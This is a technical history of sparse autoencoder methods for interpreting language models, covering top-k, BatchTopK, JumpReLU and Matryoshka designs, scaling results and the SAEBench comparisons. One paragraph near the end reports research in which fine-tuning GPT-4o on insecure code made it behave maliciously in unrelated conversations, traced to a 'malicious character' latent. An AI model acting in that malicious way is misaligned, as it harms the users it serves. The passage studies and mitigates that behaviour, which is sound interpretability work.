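The top-k rule was more than ten years old. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey tried to isolate the effect of sparsity, which existing methods combined with special activation functions, sampling steps and penalties. Their autoencoder was linear except that it kept only the k highest activations in its hidden layer. On two standard image datasets, its features gave better classification than those of several more complicated networks. They also noted that encoding was very fast, which made the method suitable for large problems.

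According to the OpenAI paper's statement of contributions, Goh suggested using top-k. In his 2016 article *Decoding The Thought Vector*, he had applied dictionary learning to the internal vectors of a network trained on photographs of faces. Gao and colleagues cite the article together with work on SAEs, but Goh learned his dictionary with k-SVD, a classical algorithm, and then decomposed each vector by orthogonal matching pursuit. Matching pursuit adds one direction at a time and can stop after a fixed number, so it can limit how many directions are used for each vector, as top-k does. That may be why Goh thought of top-k, though the paper does not give his reasons.

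The central idea in OpenAI's recipe came from older research and a member of the team who had worked on sparse coding for years. Several other details came from Anthropic's October 2023 paper. OpenAI also started the output bias at the geometric median of the data, kept the decoder columns at length 1, and adjusted the gradients for those columns in the same way. Anthropic had dropped all three by April 2024. A top-k SAE does not need columns of a fixed length, because it has no sparsity penalty that longer columns could lower, but OpenAI found that fixing the length reduced the error slightly.

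### Keeping latents alive

A latent outside the top k contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives it no gradient. A latent that is never in the top k therefore can't improve and stays dead. In tests on GPT-2 small with about 2 million latents and k = 32, up to 90% of the latents were dead when the team did nothing to prevent it.

Two measures accounted for most of the improvement. The first was initializing each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, as in Anthropic's April recipe. This also lowered the reconstruction error substantially. Gao and colleagues describe Anthropic's work as concurrent in an appendix of the preprint and in the main text of the conference version.

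The second is an extra loss term called AuxK, which the team describes as similar to Anthropic's ghost gradients:

1. Compute the residual e, which is the input minus its reconstruction.
2. Among the latents that have not activated for 10 million tokens, take the 512 with the largest inputs.
3. Use only those latents to reconstruct e, giving ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, with a weight of 1/32.

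Like ghost gradients, the extra term pushes dead latents towards the part of the input that the live latents do not reconstruct. As a dead latent's pre-activation grows, it becomes more likely to reach the top k and return to ordinary training.

AuxK doesn't need the exponential or the rescaling that ghost gradients use. It can reuse the encoder's output from the main pass, so it adds only about 10% to training compute, whereas ghost gradients roughly doubled it.

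In the 16-million-latent SAE, 7% of latents were dead. The 90% figure came from a smaller SAE on a different model, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the result is clearly better than for Anthropic's largest SAE, in which 65% of the 34 million latents were dead. By the same definition of a dead latent, OpenAI's SAE had about 15 million live latents and Anthropic's about 12 million, although OpenAI's was about half the size.

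### How the error falls with size

The team took activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and from layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small. They expected a layer near the end to contain many features without being too specialised in predicting the next token. They cut all text into passages of 64 tokens and rescaled each activation vector to length 1. They report reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation, so an error of 0.3 means 30% of the variance is unexplained.

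They first followed the approach in Anthropic's April update and looked for the lowest error at each compute budget. If C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4, their fit is

error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Raising C from one ten-millionth to one hundred-thousandth therefore lowers the error from about 0.31 to about 0.24. But Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. The lowest loss for a given budget is a sensible goal for a language model, which people train for its predictions, but they train an SAE for its latents and use the reconstruction only as a check. A larger dictionary also makes low error easier to reach because the SAE has more latents to choose from, so SAEs of different sizes can have the same error but differ in quality.

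They therefore also trained SAEs of different sizes until the error stopped falling. For GPT-4, the final error depends on the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32 and n = 131,072, ln k is 3.47 and ln n is 11.78. The first exponent is −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.20 − 1.72, or about −1.51, so the first term is 0.22. The second term is exp(−1.61), or 0.20, and the total is 0.42. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

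| Latents | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 | 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36 | 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 |

At k = 32, each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the first term. The product term makes this improvement faster at larger k. The bottom row is an extrapolation, because the team lacked the resources to train the 16-million-latent SAE to convergence and left it out of the series. The formula fails for large k, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the dimension of the residual stream.

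For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder to convergence rises roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million therefore takes about 23 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about 128 times as much compute to process, so the total compute rises by a factor of around 3,000.

#### The error that more latents do not remove

The formula's second term does not depend on n, so at k = 32 an error of 0.20 would remain no matter how large the dictionary became. This surprised the team, because an arbitrarily large SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. They included the term at Alec Radford's suggestion because the fits were much worse without it.

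They suggest that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, some of which may be close to pure noise. To test how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in GPT-2 small's activations. Error fell with dictionary size n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2's real activations. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on real data. Over the range of sizes anyone can train, the error from a noisy part would look almost constant. The team does not claim to understand the constant term fully, and a good fit over a limited range does not prove that the error has a hard floor.

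Larger subject models were also harder to decompose. The team trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's design but differ in size. At k = 32, SAEs trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

### Against ReLU, gated and ProLU autoencoders

Gao and colleagues compared top-k with the ordinary ReLU encoder and with two of the fixes proposed in April 2024, ProLU and Google DeepMind's gated SAE. With 32,768 latents, top-k had lower error than ReLU and ProLU at the same sparsity, and about the same error as the gated SAE. Its advantage over ReLU increased with dictionary size.

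They then replaced the subject model's activations with each reconstruction and measured the effect on the model's predictions. On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, top-k harmed the predictions less than all the others did, even when the reconstruction errors were equal. Its errors must therefore have fallen on parts of the activations that affect the predictions less. The results for GPT-4 were consistent with this, but the team was less confident in them.

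OpenAI trained all the rival SAEs itself, and a group usually tunes its own method most carefully. But it tried several learning rates and penalties for each rival, and for GPT-4 it used parts of Anthropic's April recipe, less than two months after Anthropic had published it. The rival SAEs had few dead latents, often fewer than the top-k ones, so top-k did not win simply by having more live latents. Gao and colleagues told readers that top-k had beaten every alternative they tried in extensive small-scale tests before the big run. Top-k's clearest advantage over the gated SAE, though, is simplicity, with one setting to choose and no auxiliary reconstruction to keep the gates open.

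### Why 98.2% and 10% describe the same autoencoder

The team ran GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction in place of its activations. The resulting loss was equal to that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The SAE still scored very well on the measure that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used, recovering 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero.

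An example with invented losses shows how both can be true. Suppose GPT-4's normal loss is 2, its loss with the SAE is 2.18, and its loss with the residual stream set to zero is 12. The share recovered is

1 − (2.18 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 98.2%

The percentage is high because setting the residual stream to zero damages the model even more than removing an MLP layer, the baseline that Bricken and colleagues used. But a difference of 0.18 is large among good language models, because each reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last. A smaller model of the same family might reach a loss of 2.18 with a tenth of the training.

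The compute figure is easier to interpret because it compares the damaged model with a working one. In February, a reader had made a similar comparison between the loss from using Bloom's SAEs and the gap between two Pythia models. The measure requires a family of models trained with different amounts of compute, which only OpenAI has for GPT-4, and it doesn't show which abilities the substitution damages. Even so, it shows that a very large SAE, applied at a single point in the model, still lost enough information to reduce performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

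### Three further tests of quality

Low error and high sparsity do not guarantee useful latents. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could assign one latent to every possible activation direction and reconstruct everything perfectly without finding any structure. Measuring the effect on the subject model's predictions has the same weakness, since such an SAE would leave them unchanged. The team therefore added three other tests.

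#### Looking for expected features

The first test checks whether an SAE has latents for things the researchers already expect a model to represent. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a review is positive, whether a text is in Swedish, whether a person is a journalist, or whether a string is base64. For each task they tried every latent in turn, fitting

p = σ(wz + b)

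where z is the latent's value before top-k, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are fitted to the labels. The score is the lowest prediction loss that any single latent achieves, averaged over the tasks. A classifier that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives the right answer a probability of 90% every time has a loss of 0.11.

Single coordinates of GPT-4's residual stream, used in place of latents, gave a loss of 0.60. The SAEs on GPT-4 did better, and their scores improved during training, although training used no labels. The largest SAE began to develop the expected features only after about 10 billion tokens. On GPT-2 small, top-k generally did better than ReLU. The test takes little compute, but it is noisy and depends on the researchers' guesses about which features are natural.

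#### Explanations that are too broad

In the second test, the team looked for explanations that predict activation wherever the latent activates (recall) and nowhere else (precision). The team argued that the automated score OpenAI had introduced in May 2023 depended mostly on recall. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2024 paper had also worked on the 2023 one, so the team was largely criticizing its own method.

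OpenAI's paper gives the example of a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" gets a high score, even though it is too broad. If "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a body of text and the latent activates on 100 of them, the explanation has perfect recall but only 10% precision. The score rarely reflects this low precision because the random test passages probably don't contain "stop". The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

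Measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator would have been extremely expensive, so the team used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which explains a latent by a set of token patterns. N2G takes a passage that activates the latent and cuts text from the front as long as the latent keeps at least half its activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with padding. If the latent still activates, that position becomes a wildcard. A good explanation of the "stop" unit would be the two patterns "don't stop" and "can't stop".

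N2G explanations of top-k latents had at least 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU latents, and only slightly lower precision. This suggests that top-k latents have fewer stray weak activations, probably because the autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations. But N2G can describe only simple patterns. In one of the preprint's examples, its explanation of a latent for "prank" and similar words has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For a latent active on digits in dates, times and identifiers, precision and recall are both about 0.05.

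The team also replaced each latent's real activation with its N2G prediction, decoded the result, and measured GPT-2 small's loss when it ran on that reconstruction. In the preprint, they emphasise that this explained more of the model than bigrams, which predict each token from the previous one alone. In the conference version, they say that this holds in the best case and that most of what the SAE reconstructs remains unexplained. The second description is more informative because a bigram model is a very weak baseline.

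#### How many predictions a latent affects

For the last test, the researchers removed one latent at a time from GPT-2 small and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, at that position and the ones that followed, 16 in total. If the model's computations are sparse, a good latent should affect a few predictions strongly and leave the rest alone. They summarised the list of changes by

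(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

which is an effective count of the scores affected. For changes of 3, 0, 0 and 0, it is 9/9 = 1. For 1, 1, 1 and 1, it is 16/4 = 4. Dividing by the length of the list gives 25% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Latents affected an effective 10% to 14% of scores, while coordinates of the residual stream affected about 60%, close to the 64% expected from random numbers. So the latents are much more selective than coordinates, both in their effects and in what activates them. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so this is good evidence that the latents capture something the model uses. However, an effect on a tenth of the vocabulary is still fairly broad.

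### Choosing k

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all these measures, but no single value of k was best on all of them. Raising k, the number of latents active on each token, made the token-pattern explanations worse, but it made the expected features easier to find and the effects on predictions more selective. On GPT-2 small, all these trends broke down at k = 512, close to the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Many latents were then active on a large share of tokens, as in principal component analysis, and looked noticeably less interpretable.

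The preprint tries to avoid the choice by changing k after training. An SAE trained with one value of k works reasonably well with a smaller one, because the strongest latents do most of the work. It also improves a little with slightly more latents, but then gets substantially worse, because the extra latents never learned to help at that position in the ranking. Adding a second reconstruction to the training loss solves this:

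loss = loss at k + (loss at 4k)/8

The resulting SAE works over the whole range of k, and also with a fixed threshold in place of top-k, but its error at the original k is slightly higher. The conference version leaves out these experiments. In a reply to a reader, Gao and colleagues recommended training a separate SAE for each k, because nobody yet knew which value made latents most interpretable.

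### What the latents respond to

Most latents in the GPT-2 SAEs seemed interpretable to the researchers, even on randomly chosen activations. One responded when a repeated sequence changed, as in "A B C D … A B X", and made further breaks in the pattern more likely. Another responded to text inside nested quotation marks and predicted the closing marks. In GPT-4 they found more complex latents, including some that responded to the same concept in several languages and some that responded to technical ideas such as algebraic rings.

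To find latents relevant to a particular behaviour, the OpenAI researchers chose words the model might or might not output, then ranked the latents by activation times gradient. They took this approach from Anthropic and from their own Transformer Debugger. They soon found a latent for profanity in GPT-2. Forcing it to negative values made the model produce much less profanity, except when copying from the prompt.

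The conference version adds a few latents chosen at random. One responds to "Academy" in the names of institutions and another to comments in computer code. A third activates most strongly on patents describing layers and openings, but its random activations include passages on neuroscience and on a scale model with a turret. Gao and colleagues say a large fraction of the random activations, especially in GPT-4, are not yet monosemantic enough, and these three latents show the reason for that caution more clearly than the selected examples do. They are too few to estimate how many latents are interpretable.

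The latents that activated most often mostly tracked position. In every SAE the team examined on GPT-2 small, one latent activated more towards the end of the passage and another more towards the beginning, each on more than a third of tokens. Some of the most frequently active latents had a partner with an almost exactly opposite direction and seemingly meaningless activations. The team suspects that these partners only cancel the first latent's mistakes. The team did not find the separate cluster of rarely active latents that had troubled Anthropic and Nanda, possibly because AuxK gives such latents an extra gradient.

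### Training 16 million latents

An SAE of this size does not fit on one processor, so the team divided it into 512 parts, each with about 33,000 latents. Top-k keeps only the strongest latents overall, so finding them requires comparing latents across parts. At every step, each part shares a limited number of its strongest candidates, which keeps communication low. Larger batches also reduce the overhead, so the team usually used 131,072 tokens at a time, 16 times as many as Anthropic had in October 2023.

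Sparsity saves most of the arithmetic in training. Each training step involves six large matrix calculations. The encoder must do the first in full to find the largest latents, but the other five need only the active latents. With k = 32, the decoder adds up 32 columns and ignores the other 16 million. In theory, this makes training up to six times faster. In practice, a straightforward implementation could be ten times slower than OpenAI's at the largest sizes.

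University groups seldom have the engineering resources that these parts of the work require, but they can implement top-k itself by replacing the activation function in one line of code and removing a term from the loss.

### What OpenAI released, and what remained unsolved

OpenAI published its code under an open-source licence (*Sparse autoencoders*, 2024), along with a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and an online viewer. Neuronpedia hosts the GPT-2 set, which includes dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. OpenAI's viewer also covers the 16-million-latent SAE, but OpenAI did not release that SAE's weights, and nobody outside the company could have run it on GPT-4 even with the weights.

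OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), calls the latents "oft-interpretable" but says many activate with no clear pattern. It adds that OpenAI had no good way to check whether an interpretation was right. Mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of latents, which would be difficult even with the new methods.

One limit of the design is that every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of its importance. The team thought that fixing only the average would be better. Passages of 64 tokens are also probably too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. In reply to readers, Gao and colleagues added that SAEs might not efficiently capture some kinds of information, such as the circular features that the MIT group had described in May, and that SAEs on the residual stream are not quite the right tool for finding circuits.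 They hoped that a reliable recipe would help other researchers reach these limits sooner, without wondering whether the problem was a badly trained SAE.

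## What others did with OpenAI's recipe

OpenAI published its top-k paper on 6 June 2024, and Anthropic tested the method in its update for the same month. Hoagy Cunningham, of the 2023 independent group, and Tom Conerly compared top-k SAEs with Google DeepMind's gated SAEs and with ordinary ones trained on an L1 penalty. Both newer designs had much lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than the ordinary SAEs, and they performed about equally well. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the gain, because Anthropic had spent less effort tuning the newer designs than its ordinary SAEs and had left out OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents.

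Anthropic was more worried about interpretability. Its own tanh penalty had improved the same trade-off in February, but had produced latents that activated too often to make sense. The new designs also produced more frequent latents:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
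| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Ordinary | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The team scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no clear difference between the designs. It had to hide the weakest activations because their pattern would have revealed the design, so the scores do not cover them. In Anthropic's automated scoring, the k = 20 and gated SAEs also scored about the same as an ordinary SAE with far worse reconstruction error.

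The most frequent latents were a problem only when k was large. With k = 100, dozens of latents activated on more than 10% of tokens and seemed meaningless, but with k = 20 the most frequent latents looked acceptable. Anthropic therefore used a smaller k, which was practical because the new designs had lower error. It also suspected that it had judged the tanh penalty too harshly.

Anthropic called top-k and gated SAEs strong, low-risk alternatives, but by January 2025 it was using JumpReLU, a rule from Google DeepMind that gives each latent its own learned threshold.

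### EleutherAI's library

EleutherAI, which had given the 2023 group a forum and computing resources, built a public library for training sparse autoencoders. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* describes the library as roughly following the recipe in OpenAI's paper by Gao and colleagues. The library uses the top-k rule and can also train transcoders, similar networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

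EleutherAI's code repository, *sparsify*, dates from 24 May 2024, thirteen days before OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI may already have been working on an SAE library and adopted top-k when the paper appeared, or it may have heard about the method early.

The library computes activations during training and never stores them. This lets people train SAEs on very large models without needing disk space for the activations, but they have to run the subject model again to try a second value of k.

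Other researchers copied more of the details. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), which uses SAEs to follow a model's development during training, uses the same encoder, decoder and loss as OpenAI's paper. It initializes the decoder to the transpose of the encoder and the output bias to the geometric median of the data. Anthropic had dropped the geometric median by April 2024, but readers of OpenAI's paper kept using it.

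### Sharing active latents across a batch

Gao and colleagues had thought it would be better to fix only the average number of active latents per token, k, than to fix the number on each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by keeping the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens.

Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, whose latents receive these inputs:

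- Token A: 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2
- Token B: 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1

Top-k keeps 3.0 and 2.0 for token A and 0.9 and 0.3 for token B. BatchTopK keeps the four largest inputs across both tokens, which are 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0.9, so A gets three latents and B gets one. If the four directions are perpendicular and the inputs are the true feature strengths, the total squared error is 2.34 with top-k and 0.18 with BatchTopK.

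This would be awkward in use, because the latents active on one token would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. So after training, Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold. They record the smallest activation that survives in each of many batches and take the average. The smallest in the example is 0.9, so if it were 1.1 in a second batch, the threshold would be 1.0.

"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" compares BatchTopK with top-k using SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, with a billion tokens for each. At the same average L0, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error on both models and degraded their predictions less. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with a single active latent were the marker at the start of each text, which carries almost no information. The paper doesn't test whether the latents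 are interpretable, but argues that they should be because the design is so similar to top-k.

BatchTopK came out of MATS and is still in use. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it reports.

### Google DeepMind's learned thresholds

Google DeepMind had already found another way to let the number of active latents vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, a paper from July 2024, replace the ReLU with a function that passes an input p unchanged if it is above a threshold θ:

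JumpReLU(p) = p if p > θ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(number of active latents)

Each latent has its own θ. To see why the penalty avoids shrinkage, take a single latent and a feature of strength x. Leaving the latent off adds a squared error of x² to the loss, while activating it at the right strength adds a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.04, activating it lowers the loss only when x is above 0.2. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty gave the same threshold but also subtracted 0.2 from every activation above it. Here a feature of strength 1 keeps an activation of 1, because shrinking the activation to 0.8 would not reduce the penalty.

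θ is hard to train because, like ProLU's threshold, it gets no gradient from a single input. But raising it from 0.200 to 0.201 does change the average loss over all the data, because the latent stops activating on the few inputs that fall between the two values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect from inputs that land in a narrow window around the threshold. For each one, they compare how much worse the reconstruction would be without the latent to how much the penalty would fall. Too narrow a window contains too few inputs and makes the estimate noisy, while too wide a window includes inputs that a small change in the threshold would not affect.

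The JumpReLU SAE is close to two earlier designs. ProLU also learned a threshold through an artificial gradient, though it used a different gradient. A gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE when its two halves share their weights, so JumpReLU is largely a simpler way to train that kind of gated SAE.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and top-k SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had 131,072 latents, and the top-k ones used OpenAI's auxiliary loss. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs always damaged the model's predictions less than gated SAEs did. They did at least as well as top-k SAEs, and often slightly better. They also took less computation to train, because JumpReLU needs neither an auxiliary loss nor a search for the largest latents.

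Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which design each came from, and found all three designs about equally interpretable. As in Anthropic's test, top-k and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that activated on over 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of any dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. The paper presents JumpReLU as a mild improvement.

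Bussmann and colleagues instead found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small, in both reconstruction and predictions, at every sparsity they tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK always had lower reconstruction error, but it damaged predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. Each team found its own design at least slightly ahead on the model it knew best, so the differences are probably small. BatchTopK keeps top-k's practical advantage of letting researchers choose the average L0 in advance.

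The version of JumpReLU that Anthropic described in January 2025 brought back the tanh penalty. In place of the number of active latents, the loss contains

λ·Σ tanh(4zᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

For a decoder column of length 1, an activation of 0.25 adds 0.76λ, one of 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and anything above 1 adds almost exactly λ. The penalty therefore nearly counts active latents, as Google DeepMind's does, but unlike a count, it has a slope that can push weak activations towards zero. A small extra penalty on latents that stay inactive helps keep them from dying. Anthropic credited Google DeepMind for the techniques and offered the settings as a starting point for outside groups. It did not explain why it preferred JumpReLU to top-k, and it had not tested every choice separately.

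### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

The largest public collections of SAEs in 2024 came from Google DeepMind and Fudan University, which chose different training methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) used JumpReLU because it reconstructed activations slightly better and let the number of active latents vary between tokens. It has separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and also covers three layers of the 27B model. The main release has over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total. Counting versions with different sparsity, there are over 2,000 SAEs.

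Google DeepMind's work took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 20 million gigabytes) to disk. EleutherAI had avoided storing activations, but Google DeepMind stored them because it trained many SAEs on the same ones. It calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than computing them again.

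Apart from the activation function, the recipe drew on work from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The bias before the encoder, the decoder columns of length 1 and the adjusted gradients came from Anthropic's October 2023 paper. Lieberum and colleagues credited both companies with initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

They released the SAEs because training a full set was too expensive for most researchers outside industry, and the largest earlier SAEs were for models that outsiders could not run. They particularly wanted people to trace circuits in larger models, as Marks and colleagues later did.

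The Fudan group, which had earlier studied Othello, chose OpenAI's method. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. There are 256 of them, because they trained two sizes at four positions in each of 32 layers. They started from top-k and made several changes:

- They rank latents by activation times the length of the decoder column, so a latent of 0.4 with a column of length 2 comes ahead of a latent of 0.6 with a column of length 1. As with Anthropic's April 2024 penalty, the columns no longer need a fixed length.
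- They start with k equal to the width of the residual stream, 4,096, and lower it to its final value over the first 10% of training. With a fixed k, some latents had not activated until halfway through.
- They leave out OpenAI's auxiliary loss, because they rarely had dead latents.
- After training, they replace top-k with a threshold that keeps k latents active on average.

He and colleagues gave a reason for the last change that also applies to ordinary top-k. A latent can stay inactive on a token just because k others are stronger, even if its own feature is present. With a threshold, whether a latent activates depends only on its own input.

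By the end of 2024, the main designs therefore differed more in training than in use:

| Design | Which latents are active in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The k largest on each token | The same |
| Llama Scope | The k largest on each token, allowing for column length | One threshold for all latents |
| BatchTopK | The n × k largest in a batch of n tokens | One threshold for all latents |
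| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold for each latent | The same |

### Does better reconstruction lead to better results?

All these groups judged their designs mainly by reconstruction at a given sparsity. It was still unclear how well this measure predicted practical usefulness. Interpretability ratings had not distinguished the designs well. In August 2024, Anthropic found that most of the newer designs performed about equally well and better than the ReLU SAE.

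Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested the question on a large scale. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with up to about 65,000 latents each, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. All of them saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, the benchmark has six tests:

- whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession
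- whether latents for general concepts have gaps, a fault called feature absorption
- whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French
- whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous knowledge of biology but leave other knowledge intact
- whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue
- whether removing the latents for one class affects only the classifier for that class

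Feature absorption happens because SAEs are trained to activate few latents. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should activate on "snake", but the SAE can lower its L0 if the "snake" latent also represents the initial S. The more general latent then activates on words that start with S except "snake", and someone who reads its top examples is unlikely to notice the exception.

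The test of irrelevant cues automates SHIFT, the procedure that Marks and colleagues used to remove gender from a classifier of professions. The score is

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

With the figures from Marks and colleagues' experiment, SHIFT without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. They picked 55 latents by hand, whereas in SAEBench a program chooses the latents, usually 20.

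#### Matryoshka autoencoders

One of the seven designs is meant to prevent absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE made of nested dictionaries. The first few thousand latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the "snake" latent is only in the larger group, the latent for words that start with S still has to respond to "snake", because the smaller group has nothing else to represent the initial S. The versions in SAEBench combine this with BatchTopK.

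#### What the comparison found

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed in order by top-k, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal (an annealed-penalty design) and ReLU SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, though fifth in reconstruction, did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption and the removal of irrelevant cues. They led by 30% to 40% on those two. P-anneal SAEs also had less absorption than gated SAEs, despite worse reconstruction.

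The ReLU SAE had the worst reconstruction and did worse than the other designs on most of the practical tests. So the move away from the L1 penalty in 2024 probably made SAEs more useful. Among the newer designs, though, a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity was a poor predictor of usefulness.

Larger dictionaries showed the same conflict. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but it also increased absorption and, for most designs, made irrelevant cues harder to remove. Matryoshka SAEs were the exception, as their absorption rose only slightly and removal generally improved. Gemma Scope's SAEs, which go up to a million latents, showed a similar decline. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, because a concept captured by one latent in a small dictionary may be spread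 over many in a large one.

No single L0 was best either, but values between 50 and 150 were a reasonable compromise. OpenAI likewise found that the best value of k depended on the test.

The benchmark covers few concepts and its scores are noisy. Matryoshka's advantage at removing irrelevant cues did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions poorly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting does not guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

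Karvonen and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier comparison with random transformers, which had made interpretability scores hard to trust. SAEs from a trained Pythia model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability than SAEs from a randomised one. The trained model's SAEs did much better on the tests of known concepts and irrelevant cues, while the randomised model's SAEs did no better than single coordinates of the residual stream. These tests can therefore detect something the model learned, which automated explanations mostly could not.

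On several of the tasks, techniques without SAEs did better than any of the SAEs, which is a harder problem for the method. The benchmark helps researchers choose between SAEs for a task, but it doesn't show that they should use one.

### The method at the three companies in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It had trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, including kinds unlike those in the training examples. Classifiers built on SAE latents did worse than linear classifiers trained directly on the activations, and the linear classifiers also require less computation. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

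That same year, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to study why training GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the model's SAE latents before and after this training and found several that seemed to represent a malicious character. Strengthening one made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced the bad behaviour.

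The two results are compatible. Google DeepMind knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples, so it could train a classifier. OpenAI did not know in advance what the training had changed, and used an SAE to get a list of candidates to examine. Marks and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they defended SAEs against methods that start from labels.

Google also continued to release SAEs. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a 2025 collection covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The collection includes transcoders as well as SAEs, so that researchers can trace how representations in one part of a model affect another. A June 2026 update from Anthropic's fellows programme on a new variant, turn-averaged SAEs, still describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

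## Which ideas moved, how fast, and through which channels

By January 2025 Anthropic was training its SAEs with JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind had published the previous July. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues credit the Google DeepMind paper by name in *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, so the source is clear. Most cases are less clear because several groups were working on the same problem and had read the same older papers, so they could have arrived at the same method separately.

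### How to tell transfer from independent arrival

Four kinds of evidence can show that an idea passed from one group to another:

- One group reuses another's code. This is the strongest evidence, because code brings arbitrary choices and mistakes along with the idea.
- Researchers name the person who suggested the idea to them.
- Researchers cite another group for a specific technique. This shows that they knew the earlier work when they wrote their paper, but they may have found the technique themselves and then cited whoever published first.
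- Members of one group read the other's draft. They then had the opportunity to take the idea, which doesn't mean that they did.

The citations in OpenAI's June 2024 paper are more informative than most, because Gao and colleagues vary their wording. They start the output bias at the geometric median and keep the decoder columns at length 1 "following" Anthropic's October 2023 study, and they adjust the gradients as that study describes. They call their auxiliary loss "similar to" ghost gradients. Both companies start each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, and Gao and colleagues call Anthropic's work on this "concurrent".

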